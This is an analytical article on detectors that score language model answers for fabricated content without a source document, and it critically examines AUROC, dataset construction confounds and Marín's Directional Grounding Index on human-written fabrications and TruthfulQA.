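# How well zero-context detectors separate fabricated from grounded language model outputs

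## What a zero-context detector is and how it is scored

Large language models sometimes produce fluent answers that contain invented content, such as a court ruling or drug trial that never happened. The literature calls this hallucination, confabulation or fabrication. A hallucination detector scores each answer by how likely it is to contain invented content. The usual check compares an answer with a source document, a text the answer is supposed to be based on, but a zero-context detector scores the answer without one.

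*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of true and false answers, includes a question that shows the difficulty. It asks which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. The grounded answer, the one that a source supports, is U.S. Highway 60. The fabricated answer is U.S. Highway 70, which differs by one digit. Anyone who has the accompanying passage about the road can easily tell which answer is right, because the passage names Highway 60. Without the passage, a detector must base its score on the words of the question and answer, on what it learned in training, or on the model that wrote the answer, if that model is open to inspection.

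Whether an answer is true, whether a source supports it, and whether it looks invented are three separate questions. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) adopts a definition of hallucination that covers content that is incorrect, contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. But even an ordinary answer can be true without support from the source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes two labelling rules. The faithfulness rule counts an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support in the reference, while the factual rule does so only if a claim contradicts the reference or is verifiably false. The rules agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They disagree on "U.S. Highway 60, which also runs through Louisville", because the added detail is true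 but does not appear in the reference.

Whether an output looks invented depends on its wording, not on whether it is true. The answer "Highway 70" names a real road and looks ordinary even if it is wrong, while a true answer about an obscure statute may read like a parody. A detector given only the text measures some property of the wording, which its users hope tracks truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition of hallucination assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view of how much of that world the model was given, and a policy for handling conflicting evidence. Zero-context tests are often imprecise about the reference world. The detector has no reference except the world at large, but the labels may come from one particular passage.

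### Four levels of access

In the strictest setting, the detector sees only a question and an answer. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this setting, which could arise when a news agency or a social media platform must judge text without knowing which model wrote it. The detector is a language model that lists criteria suited to the case, gives each a weight, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and adds up the weighted scores. For the claim that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, it put 60% of the weight on factual grounding, stated that the Games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gave a final score of 1 out of 10. A detector without documents can therefore still draw on a great deal of knowledge, in this case knowledge stored in the judge model's parameters.

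If the model that wrote the answer is available, a detector can ask it the same question again. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind, checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original. A fact the model learned well should recur each time, while a guess should vary. But if the model repeats a mistake, such as Highway 70, on every run, the samples agree and the detector passes the answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, classes this method as black-box together with methods that read a single answer, because both need only output text. Of the two, only the single-answer methods can be used when the model is unknown, because an unknown model can't be resampled.

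A third kind of detector uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Perplexity, the simplest score, summarises how improbable the answer's tokens were on average. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores short runs of adjacent whole words instead, because averaging over a long answer can hide one doubtful name. The method needs a single response and its token probabilities.

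Detectors that use hidden states, the vectors a network computes internally on the way to each token, need the most access to the model. They usually rely on a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues found that more access raised the best attainable performance, but the gains were not reliable across settings.

A detector can use the internals of a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) pass a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" through a model they can inspect, and turn its probabilities or hidden states into a truth score between 0 and 1. The claim may come from a person or any other system. The researchers leave out sampling methods, which would need the prompt that led to the claim.

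### Embeddings, cosine similarity and entailment

Several text-only detectors start from a sentence embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network called an encoder computes to represent a text. The encoders that Marín (2026) compares in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* produce 384 or 768 numbers for a text of any length. Their training pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, and texts count as related largely because they share a topic and vocabulary. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" differ by one word, so their vectors should lie close together even though the second sentence is false. Marín therefore predicts that any detector built on such vectors will miss same-frame errors, which are false answers that keep the vocabulary and sentence form of the true one, but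 acknowledges that this has not been formally proved.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When a document is available, the natural comparison is between the answer and the document. For systems that retrieve documents before they answer, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) computes one minus the cosine between the answer and the closest retrieved document, and treats a high value as a sign of hallucination. Without a document, the answer can only be compared with the question. The cosine then measures how close the answer stays to the question's subject, and both highway answers stay close to it.

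Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). For example, "The byway starts at Highway 60" entails "Highway 60 reaches the byway" but not "The byway is scenic". A classifier trained on labelled pairs of sentences outputs a probability of entailment. *The Semantic Illusion* uses retrieved documents as premises. It finds the document that best entails each sentence of the answer, then scores the answer by its worst-supported sentence. The NLI baseline in Marín's experiments uses the question as the premise instead. This is an odd use of NLI, because a question asserts very little and so entails hardly any answer. The resulting number probably reflects how well the two texts fit together in some looser sense. Poor results from this baseline are therefore weak evidence about how well NLI works with a proper source.

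### AUROC

Detectors report scores on different scales, and researchers mostly compare them by how well they rank answers. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen grounded answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fabricated one, with ties counted as half. Some papers give high scores to fabrication instead and measure how often the fabricated answer scores higher, which produces the same AUROC.

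Suppose a detector gives three grounded answers the scores 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, and three fabricated answers 0.33, 0.20 and 0.10, where higher means better grounded. That makes nine comparisons. The grounded scores 0.42 and 0.35 each beat all three fabricated scores, for six wins. The score of 0.30 beats 0.20 and 0.10 and loses to 0.33. Eight wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.89. (If the lists stand in order of question, the paired detection rate, which compares only the two answers to the same question, is three out of three, so the two measures are not interchangeable.)

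An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a detector that assigns scores at random, whose expected AUROC is 0.50. A detector that gives every answer the same score also has an AUROC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. A score with an AUROC below 0.5 still carries information but tends to rank answers in the wrong direction. Marín reports 0.365 for the cosine between question and answer on one dataset, so the false answer had the higher cosine in about 63% of comparisons. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.635, but a reversal chosen after looking at the labels may not work on another dataset.

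AUROC does not specify a threshold for flagging answers. In the example, a rule that flags everything below 0.34 catches all three fabrications but also flags the grounded answer at 0.30. A rule that flags everything below 0.25 flags no grounded answers but misses the fabrication at 0.33. Both rules use the same detector, which has an AUROC of 0.89. Two detectors can also have the same AUROC but differ in where they make mistakes. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates this with three ROC curves that have different shapes but equal areas under them.

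Nor does AUROC tell a user how many alarms will be correct, because that depends on how common fabrication is. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on hospital alarms, gives the relation:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity is the share of fabricated answers that the detector flags, specificity is the share of grounded answers that it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all answers that are fabricated. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.934, a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. When half of all cases are positive, 94.4% of the cases it flags are positive, but this share falls to 47.2% when 5% of all cases are positive. Many detector benchmarks contain equal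 numbers of grounded and fabricated answers, which is convenient for measurement but probably far from the mix that a deployed system produces.

### Where the false answers come from

To compute an AUROC, researchers need answers that they know to be false, and there are four common ways to get them.

The easiest method is prompted fabrication, which means instructing a language model to write something false. For the question-answering part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, each with its right answer and the relevant passage. They told it to act as a generator of hallucinated answers that sound plausible but are factually incorrect. The prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of generality, and drawing a bad inference. It also limited the false answer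 to about five words more than the right one. ChatGPT wrote one false answer after receiving the whole instruction at once and another after receiving it in stages over a conversation. It was then prompted to pick the more plausible of the two. The same procedure, with other instructions, produced false dialogue replies and false summaries, for a total of 30,000 false outputs, 10,000 of each of the three kinds.

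People can write the false answers instead. This removes any patterns specific to a model's output when it is told to fabricate, but adds the writer's own habits. Large sets are expensive to write, so they tend to be small. One person wrote all 212 false answers in one of Marín's datasets.

Researchers can also create a false answer by altering a true one. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) corrupt responses with methods such as swapping an entity, changing a number or flipping a negation. The advantage is that length and style hardly change. However, the errors are mechanical, and careless edits can introduce a pattern of their own, for instance if the word "not" appears mainly in the false answers.

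The last way is to collect natural errors, which a model makes while trying to answer normally. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had models answer questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini then compared each response with the reference and marked it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and they dropped the abstentions. Because the same model wrote both the true and the false answers, a detector can't use authorship to infer the label, but the labels depend on the judge's accuracy. HaluEval also includes natural errors, labelled by people. Three people labelled each of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to user queries, and found hallucination in 977 of them, or 19.5%. For this part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues kept the queries on which three sampled responses agreed least, because they expected more hallucination there, so the 19.5% is not a general error rate.

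The choice among these methods matters because a detector can score well by picking up any difference between the two groups of answers. In HaluEval's question-answering set, ChatGPT wrote every false answer and none of the true ones, so a program that only recognised ChatGPT's phrasing could reach a high AUROC. If ChatGPT had written the true answers and people the false ones, the same program would fall far below 0.5. This is the authorship confound, one type of construction artifact, which is a difference between the groups that comes from how the dataset was built.

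Answer length is a cruder cue that can separate hallucinated from faithful answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that, across 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Counting words would separate many of those pairs. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that false answers were longer, both in HaluEval and among responses that Mistral generated normally. On the Mistral responses, simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Testing on natural errors therefore does not fully remove the length difference. A link between length and error that arises in normal use might be worth exploiting, but a detector that relies on it would pass a short false answer and flag a long true one.

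A high score alone does not show which difference between fabricated and grounded text a detector has found. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on HaluEval, then withheld the source passage at test time. On question answering, its F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fabrications caught, fell from 0.97 to 0.96. The paper attributes this small drop to implausible names and numbers in the false answers, which the classifier can flag without the passage. That may be right for some of the answers, but it is hard to see how it explains the Highway 70 example. A classifier that had learned the style of prompted fabrication would have shown the same small drop.

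Marín thinks a method that reaches 95% on HaluEval is most likely detecting traces of the prompt that asked for false answers, and that these traces would be absent in use because nobody asks a deployed model to produce falsehoods. This is an inference about detectors in general from experiments on a few. Testing it requires false answers to the same questions generated in different ways, or a control that uses only surface features.

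## The Directional Grounding Index on 142 human-written fabrications

Javier Marín, an independent researcher, proposed the Directional Grounding Index (DGI) for answers that come without a source document. Marín assumes that the step from a question to a good answer runs in a typical direction in embedding space, and that an answer with invented content departs from that direction. The index requires an encoder and a set of verified question-answer pairs, but no second language model, repeated sampling or examples of fabricated answers.

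In the first two versions of the paper, from early 2026, the index reached an AUROC of 0.958 on fabrications that a person wrote. A language model wrote the grounded answers, so the index may have distinguished human writing from model writing rather than fabricated answers from grounded ones. The score would be valuable if it reflected fabrication, because the index is a single calculation that takes little compute.

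### Computing the index

The calculation has five steps:

1. Embed the question and the answer, and divide each vector by its length, so that both have length 1. Call the results q and r.
2. Subtract q from r. The difference is the step from question to answer.
3. Divide the step by its own length, which leaves only its direction.
4. Do the same for every pair in a reference set of verified grounded answers. Average the directions and divide the average by its length. The result is the mean direction, μ.
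5. Take the dot product of the new answer's direction and μ: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products.

The index is the cosine similarity between the new step and the mean direction of the reference steps. Marín divides each reference step by its length before averaging so that long steps don't count for more than short ones.

This example uses embeddings with two entries, although real ones have hundreds. Suppose the reference set has two pairs, whose steps have the directions (0, 1) and (−0.96, 0.28). Their average is (−0.48, 0.64), which has length 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 gives a mean direction of (−0.6, 0.8). For a new question at (1, 0) and an answer at (0, 1), the step is (−1, 1) and its direction is about (−0.71, 0.71). The score is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.99. An answer at (0, −1) gives the direction (−0.71, −0.71) and a score of 0.71 × 0.6 − 0.71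 × 0.8, or about −0.14.

These two answers have the same cosine similarity to the question, because both lie at a right angle to it. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity depends only on the length of the step from question to answer (the squared length equals 2 minus twice the cosine). DGI divides out that length and measures only the step's direction.

The same example shows why same-frame errors are a problem. A false answer that differs from the true one by one word might lie at about (0.10, 0.99), close to the true answer at (0, 1). Its score rounds to 1.00, slightly better than the true answer's 0.99.

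Marín also tests a local variant, which averages the steps of only the 15 questions in the reference set nearest to the new question, instead of using one mean direction for all questions. This should help if, for example, good answers to medical questions move in a different direction from good answers to legal ones.

The reference questions cover different subjects, so the parts of the steps that depend on subject matter should largely cancel in the mean direction, leaving whatever the answers have in common. Part of that may be a tendency to stay within the vocabulary of the question's subject, which the theory requires. But the mean direction also reflects the change from a question to a statement, the answers' typical length and, if one writer produced them all, that writer's style.

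### The test and its results

The test set contains fabrications about finance, medicine and law that redefine terms or invent institutions or mechanisms. Marín wrote them as typical cases of what he calls confabulation, meaning content that is foreign to the subject of the question. In an example from Groundlens, the open-source Python package in which he distributes the index, a model asked about CRISPR gene editing describes protein-folding correction instead. The set does not include errors such as naming Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. The test therefore covers only the kind of error the index is meant to catch, and its result does not apply to false answers in general.

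The encoder for the main results was sentence-t5-large, which produces vectors of 768 entries. The NLI baseline was a small off-the-shelf classifier.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval | Fabrications caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGI, one mean direction | 0.958 | 0.924–0.992 | 84% |
| DGI, 15 nearest neighbours | 0.965 | 0.931–0.999 | 87% |
| NLI baseline | 0.611 | 0.527–0.695 | 19% |

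Marín pools finance, medicine and law in these figures and gives no separate AUROC for each. The local variant's gain of 0.007 is not statistically significant.

He explains the weak NLI result by the quality of the fabrications, which are coherent sentences that fit the question and so leave little for an entailment classifier to detect. That is plausible, but the index also had a simpler advantage, because it compared each new answer with a set of grounded answers that the NLI classifier lacked. A fairer baseline would have used the same reference answers, for instance by measuring how close each new answer is to them.

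The choice of encoder had a large effect. The AUROC was 0.880 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.800 with the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Marín attributes the differences to dimension, arguing that a space with more dimensions resolves directions more finely. Other properties of the encoders must matter too, because all-mpnet-base-v2 and sentence-t5-large both produce 768-dimensional vectors, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.078. That is almost as large as the 0.080 gap between all-mpnet-base-v2 and MiniLM, which produces 384-dimensional vectors.

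The preprint gives 142 as the number of fabrications, but it may be the total of grounded and fabricated answers. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives a margin of about ±0.034 for 71 answers of each kind and about ±0.024 for 142 of each. The reported margin is ±0.034, and the margins for the other two encoders also fit 71 of each. Either way, the margin covers only the chance involved in which items entered the set, not how the result might change with a different writer.

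### The 3.8% loss between fields

Marín also reports a "cross-domain degradation" of 3.8% but does not explain how he calculated it. The phrase suggests that he fitted the mean direction on one field, tested it on another, and compared the result with a test within one field. The figure could be a drop of 0.038 in AUROC or a relative drop of 3.8%, but either would lower the AUROC from 0.958 to about 0.92.

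More importantly, it is unclear whether 3.8% is an average. With three fields, there are six ways to fit a direction on one field and test it on another. An average drop of 0.038 could mean six similar small drops, or no drop in five combinations and a drop of 0.23 in the sixth. A hospital that wanted to use a direction fitted on legal answers would need to know which of these happened.

Marín takes the small loss as evidence that realistic fabrications differ from grounded text in much the same way across subjects. He contrasts this with prompted fabrications from HaluEval, where a direction fitted on one part of the dataset performed at about chance on another. But the same two people wrote the 142 fabrications in every field, so an index that responded to their writing style should also transfer well from medicine to law.

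### Differing accounts of the calibration

Calibrating this index means choosing the reference pairs that determine the mean direction. Marín's accounts of how he did this for the 0.958 result do not agree. His abstract gives the number without mentioning calibration, and uses "domain-specific" only for lower scores on three outside datasets. The method description defines the reference set as verified grounded pairs but omits their number and origin. The results table labels the detector "global", which in the paper means a single mean direction for all questions.

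The June 2026 software page for Groundlens instead attributes 0.958 to "domain calibration" and gives about 0.8 for the packaged general-purpose direction. It recommends calibrating with at least 200 questions from the user's own field and says this typically raises the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.99.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile. If a direction fitted on another field costs only 3.8%, as the preprint has it, then fitting to the right field can hardly be worth the 0.16 between 0.8 and 0.958. The encoder offers a simpler explanation. The May 2026 release page for Groundlens names all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the package's encoder, and this is the encoder that scored 0.800 in the preprint. The higher figure came from sentence-t5-large. A user who calibrates the package on 200 legal questions but keeps the small encoder may therefore gain much less than the page suggests. (The page also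 cites the wrong paper for the 0.958, or at least an unexpected one: by its own list of references, the citation leads to Marín's *Rotational Dynamics of Factual Constraint Processing in Large Language Models*.)

The grounded answers in the test may also have belonged to the reference set. If so, each of them pulled the mean direction slightly towards itself, while the fabricated answers did not. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that all steps pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, so that there was nothing to detect, and that 142 grounded answers served as both reference and test items. Each grounded answer would then score about 1/√142, or 0.084, on average, and each fabricated answer about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036 in both groups. The overlap alone would produce an AUROC of about 0.95.

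Steps between real texts are far from random, and a true and a false answer to the same question share much of their direction, so any real inflation would probably be smaller. On another dataset, Marín left a fifth of the pairs out of the average and tested on those, and the score fell from 0.579 to 0.535. He describes no such split for the 142-item test.

### One writer for each label

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grounded answers in this set, and a person wrote the fabricated ones. The detector's author prepared the whole set. Like HaluEval's question-answering set, this one has the authorship confound.

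A detector that did nothing but recognise Claude's prose, giving 1 to every answer by Claude and 0 to every answer by the person, would have an AUROC of 1.0 on this set, higher than the index achieved.

The index's mean direction comes from grounded answers. If Claude also wrote those, a high score partly means that an answer reads like Claude, and an answer in any other voice would tend to score lower, whether or not it was true. This could happen even though the fitting data included no human-written answers.

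The confound would disappear if Claude and the person each wrote half of the grounded answers and half of the fabricated ones. A random pair of one grounded and one fabricated answer would then have four equally likely combinations of authors. The detector that recognises only Claude would rank the pair correctly if Claude wrote the grounded answer and the person wrote the fabricated one, rank it incorrectly if the authors were reversed, and give a tie in the two cases where the same author wrote both. Its AUROC would therefore be (1 + 0 + ½ + ½) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

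A detector that responds to both author and truth would score in between. For example, suppose a detector gives 3 to Claude's true answers, 2 to Claude's false ones, 1 to the person's true ones and 0 to the person's false ones. It would score 1.0 on the original design. On the crossed design, it would score the true answer higher in three of the four kinds of comparison, but it would score Claude's false answers above the person's true ones.

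| What the detector responds to | AUROC, one author per label | AUROC, both authors for both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Author only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly author, partly truth | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Truth only | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The original design can't distinguish these three detectors, and partly mixing authors across the grounded and fabricated answers reduces the problem only in proportion to the mixing. If Claude wrote a share p of the grounded answers and a share s of the fabricated ones, the author-only detector has an AUROC of 0.5 + (p − s)/2. This is still 0.80 if Claude wrote 80% of the grounded answers and 20% of the fabricated ones.

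A crossed set would also allow a separate AUROC for each author. In the "mostly author" case, both would be 1.0, which would show that the detector does respond to truth. The reference answers should come from both authors or from neither, since a direction fitted to Claude alone would favour Claude again. Claude's false answers would be prompted fabrications, which may have a style of their own, so comparing the person's true and false answers would probably be more informative. Marín's later set of 212 questions adds false answers by a model, but no true answers by a person.

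This doesn't prove that authorship produced the 0.958. Encoders mainly reflect subject matter, and these fabrications introduce foreign subject matter by design, which should move the vectors no matter who wrote the text. Some of the score probably comes from that, but the 142 items give no way to estimate how much.

### The stated limits of Groundlens

Marín's later descriptions of the software are more explicit about the influence of style. In May 2026, the Groundlens release page described the package as a hallucination detector. A DGI above 0.30 was a pass, a score between 0 and 0.30 was flagged as possible confabulation, and a negative score was labelled high risk. By June, the Groundlens page described the same tool as triage. It kept the thresholds as aids to interpretation and advised users to rank answers and have people review the lowest-ranked ones.

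By 24 August the online demo carried a much stronger warning. In it, Marín explains that the general-purpose direction comes from 212 answers, all written by one model in one style. "Text written any other way scores low however faithful it is," he writes. He says a low score means that an answer is not comparable to those answers, not that it is wrong. The demo's two examples without a source document both get low scores, and he tells users not to judge the first one's accuracy by its score.

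This warning is about the direction used in the demo, which may differ from the one behind the 142-item result. But the formula is the same, and the behaviour it warns of would let the index separate Claude's answers from a person's whether or not they are true. The warning is the best available evidence that authorship contributed to the 0.958.

It also weakens one of the package's selling points. The June page for Groundlens contrasts the index with using a second language model as a judge, and states that scores remain comparable over time because the geometry does not change with model upgrades. But when a company replaces the model that writes its answers, the new model's style may shift every score under the same formula, even if its accuracy stays the same. A later readme offers Groundlens as a plug-in that lets an assistant check its own draft before replying. When no source document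 is available and the check falls back on DGI, an assistant whose style differs from that of the 212 answers would get low scores on good drafts.

The demo's remedy is to fit the index to the user's own material. If a company builds the reference set from verified answers by the same model it wants to monitor, true and false answers have the same author, so style no longer distinguishes them. This is a sensible way to use the index, but it is a different task from the 142-item test, and the 0.958 result doesn't show how well the index performs on it.

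Groundlens's project card describes the package as "verification triage, not truth detection" and calls its inability to detect same-frame errors a theorem, although the preprint leaves the formal proof open. Marín calls this limit the "register wall" in *detecting llms hallucinations without a second model*, a funding request on the charitable grants site Manifund. He puts the reliability of his embedding methods at 70% overall, or 80 to 90% as a first filter, but he does not define reliability there, so these percentages can't be compared with an AUROC.

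### How many alarms would be correct

On the 142 items, the index caught 84% of the fabrications at the threshold that flags 10% of grounded answers. If it worked equally well in use and 5% of a system's answers were fabricated, 1,000 answers would include 50 fabricated and 950 grounded ones. The index would flag 42 of the fabricated answers and 95 of the grounded ones, so about 31% of the 137 flagged answers would be fabricated.

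This is still useful to a reviewer. Answers picked at random would be fabricated 5% of the time, and about 9% of alarms from the NLI baseline, which caught 19% of fabrications at the same false-alarm rate, would be correct. But more than two thirds of the index's alarms would be for grounded answers, and it would miss 8 fabrications. If only 1% of answers were fabricated, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

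A change in the monitored system's writing style could do similar damage. If it put half of the grounded answers below the threshold, there would be 475 false alarms instead of 95. Even if the detector still caught the same 42 fabrications, only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

The software's suggested settings do not fit these rates well. Example code on the June page for Groundlens sends the lowest-scoring 5% of answers to a reviewer. This limits review to 50 answers in 1,000, but the preprint reports no detection rate for a cutoff that strict. The later Groundlens readme has a monitoring rule that raises an alert when more than 5% of checks fail. If those checks used the index at the 10% threshold, the alert would go off even for a system that never fabricated anything.

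### Reviews and replications

Marín posted the paper on 15 March 2026 on Qeios, a platform that publishes preprints and invites open reviews of them. On 7 April, Sciety, a site that gathers public evaluations of preprints, listed none for the paper. The Groundlens project card from May nevertheless describes this paper and two others by Marín as peer-reviewed.

No independent group appears to have replicated the 142-item result. Checking the reported numbers should be easy, because the package has a command that runs a fabrication benchmark and, according to the preprint, the test data will be released with the code. But running the same items again would reproduce the authorship confound. Addressing that confound would require new answers from other writers.

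## TruthfulQA: false answers worded like true ones

The 142 fabrications included no same-frame errors, so Marín tested those with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The same three people wrote its true and false answers, so a detector cannot separate them by recognizing who wrote them, as it could on the 142 items.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. They tried a first batch on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more that they expected some people and models to get wrong, without trying them on GPT-3 first.

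Each question has several true and several false reference answers. Lin and colleagues took the true ones from Wikipedia or another listed source and added variations. For the false ones, they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", one true answer is that it was cremated, and the searches found theories that it is frozen or buried under Disneyland. The standard of truth is strict, but "No comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false.

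An outside reader saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the labels on 7% of the questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reader was wrong in some of these cases. The sources of the answers are a more serious problem for detector tests. The true answers came largely from reference works and the false ones partly from collections of myths, so the two groups could differ in wording even though the same people wrote both.

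### Three types of error and the Canberra argument

Marín sorts hallucinations by where the answer's embedding lies. For each question, he defines a "plausibility region" that contains the embeddings of all answers that share vocabulary, named entities and sentence form with grounded answers. An answer is unfaithful (Type I) if the system had a source document but the answer lies closer to the question than to the document. An answer outside the plausibility region is a confabulation (Type II). A false answer inside the region is a factual error within frame (Type III), or a same-frame error. Only confabulations and same-frame errors matter for a zero-context detector.

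Marín's example of a same-frame error is the answer "Sydney" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and both fit the question, so an encoder trained to place related texts close together should place them near each other. The training objective does not take into account whether an answer is true. Marín concludes that the step from the question to "Sydney" is statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra", though he reports no measurement for this pair.

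If that is right, DGI, which scores the direction of the step, should do no better than chance on same-frame errors.

### The scores on TruthfulQA

Marín tested the prediction on 817 pairs, each with one true and one false answer to the same question. He doesn't explain how he chose the two answers from the several available. The logistic regression in the table is a classifier that uses labelled examples to learn a weight for each entry of an embedding.

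| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between question and answer | 0.365 | 0.340–0.392 |
| DGI, direction fitted on all true answers | 0.579 | 0.551–0.607 |
| DGI, held-out answers | 0.535 | 0.473–0.600 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.731 | 0.706–0.756 |
| NLI baseline | 0.311 | 0.286–0.336 |

Marín says that all of these results support his prediction. The held-out DGI score does, because it is close to chance. The cosine score is harder to reconcile with the prediction. It would be about 0.5 if true and false answers were inseparable by angle, but it is well below that, so the false answers tend to lie closer to the question.

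One likely reason is that false answers based on misconceptions usually keep the question's premise and repeat its words, while true answers often contradict the premise. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that if you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. A true answer such as "Nothing in particular" would share almost no words with the question. Because the true and false answers in pairs like this differ in sentence form, TruthfulQA is a less strict test of same-frame errors than the Canberra example suggests.

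The NLI figure was 0.539 in version 2 of the paper and is 0.311 in version 3, with no explanation for the change in either version. A reversed sign can't be the cause, since it would turn 0.539 into 0.461. The change matters because Marín uses the lower figure in version 3 to argue that same-frame errors actively mislead entailment classifiers, whereas 0.539 would only have meant that the classifier was nearly useless. Marín attributes the low score to the classifier scoring confident misconceptions above hedged truths. The classifier might also simply give low scores to answers that begin with "No".

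### How much the fitted direction leaked

DGI has two scores because Marín computed the mean direction in two ways. For the 0.579, he averaged the steps of all the true answers and then scored those same answers. This is leakage, because the detector had already used their labels and each answer had shifted the direction slightly towards itself. For the 0.535, he left a fifth of the data out of the average and tested on that fifth.

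The pull is stronger when the reference steps agree less. If there are N steps and their average has length R before it is rescaled to length 1, each true answer's own step adds 1/(N × R) to its score. With 817 steps and an assumed R of 0.3, this is about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. The false answer to the same question also gains a little if it lies close to the true one. Leakage should therefore be small when the steps share a clear common direction. If the steps were random directions in 768 dimensions, R would be only about 0.035, and the overlap alone would produce an AUROC of about 0.75.

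The drop from 0.579 to 0.535, which Marín takes as confirmation of leakage, could also be due to chance, because the interval for the held-out score includes 0.579. Marín describes the test as 5-fold cross-validation, in which every pair is held out once, yet the interval is more than twice as wide as the one for all 817 pairs. A test on a single fifth, or 163 pairs, would give about that width. The result is compatible with no signal or a weak one, and neither would make a usable detector.

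Version 1 of the paper gave DGI a much higher score on TruthfulQA, 0.76. That would put it above the logistic regression and would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the index can't detect same-frame errors. Leakage through a single mean direction does not seem to explain the difference, because the 0.579 in version 3 already includes it. Something else in the setup must have changed, and version 3 does not identify it. The 0.76 may have come from the local variant, which averages the 15 nearest reference questions. If the test questions stayed in the reference set, each question's nearest neighbour would be itself, and its own true answer would supply one of only 15 steps, making the leakage far larger.

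### Does the regression read style or truth?

Marín attributes the logistic regression's 0.731, the best score in the table, to the answers' writing style rather than their truth. He says the true answers are longer and hedged, the false ones are shorter and more direct, and the classifier detects that difference. He reports no word counts for the two groups and no test with the difference removed, so support for his explanation has to come from other work on the benchmark.

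*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a different shortcut. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, built a simple decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The tree uses two rules. An option that implies another can't be the only correct one, and an option that differs from all the rest is probably right. When Turner had a language model apply the rules, it got about two thirds of the questions right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

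The shortcut exists because Lin and colleagues wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, to recognise different wordings of the same reply. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer per question. They chose the false answers by hand to resemble the true ones in format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher with two options than with the original set. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options, and concluded that past results were probably valid. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because guessing alone gets 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

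Both of Turner's rules compare the options with each other, while Marín's regression scores one answer at a time, so neither rule can explain his result.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) computed six surface features of each answer in the new two-option version of TruthfulQA: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how often it repeats words. A logistic regression on these features, without the question or any embedding, reached an AUROC of 0.715 on 790 pairs. This is almost as high as Marín's 0.731, so surface wording could account for most of his score.

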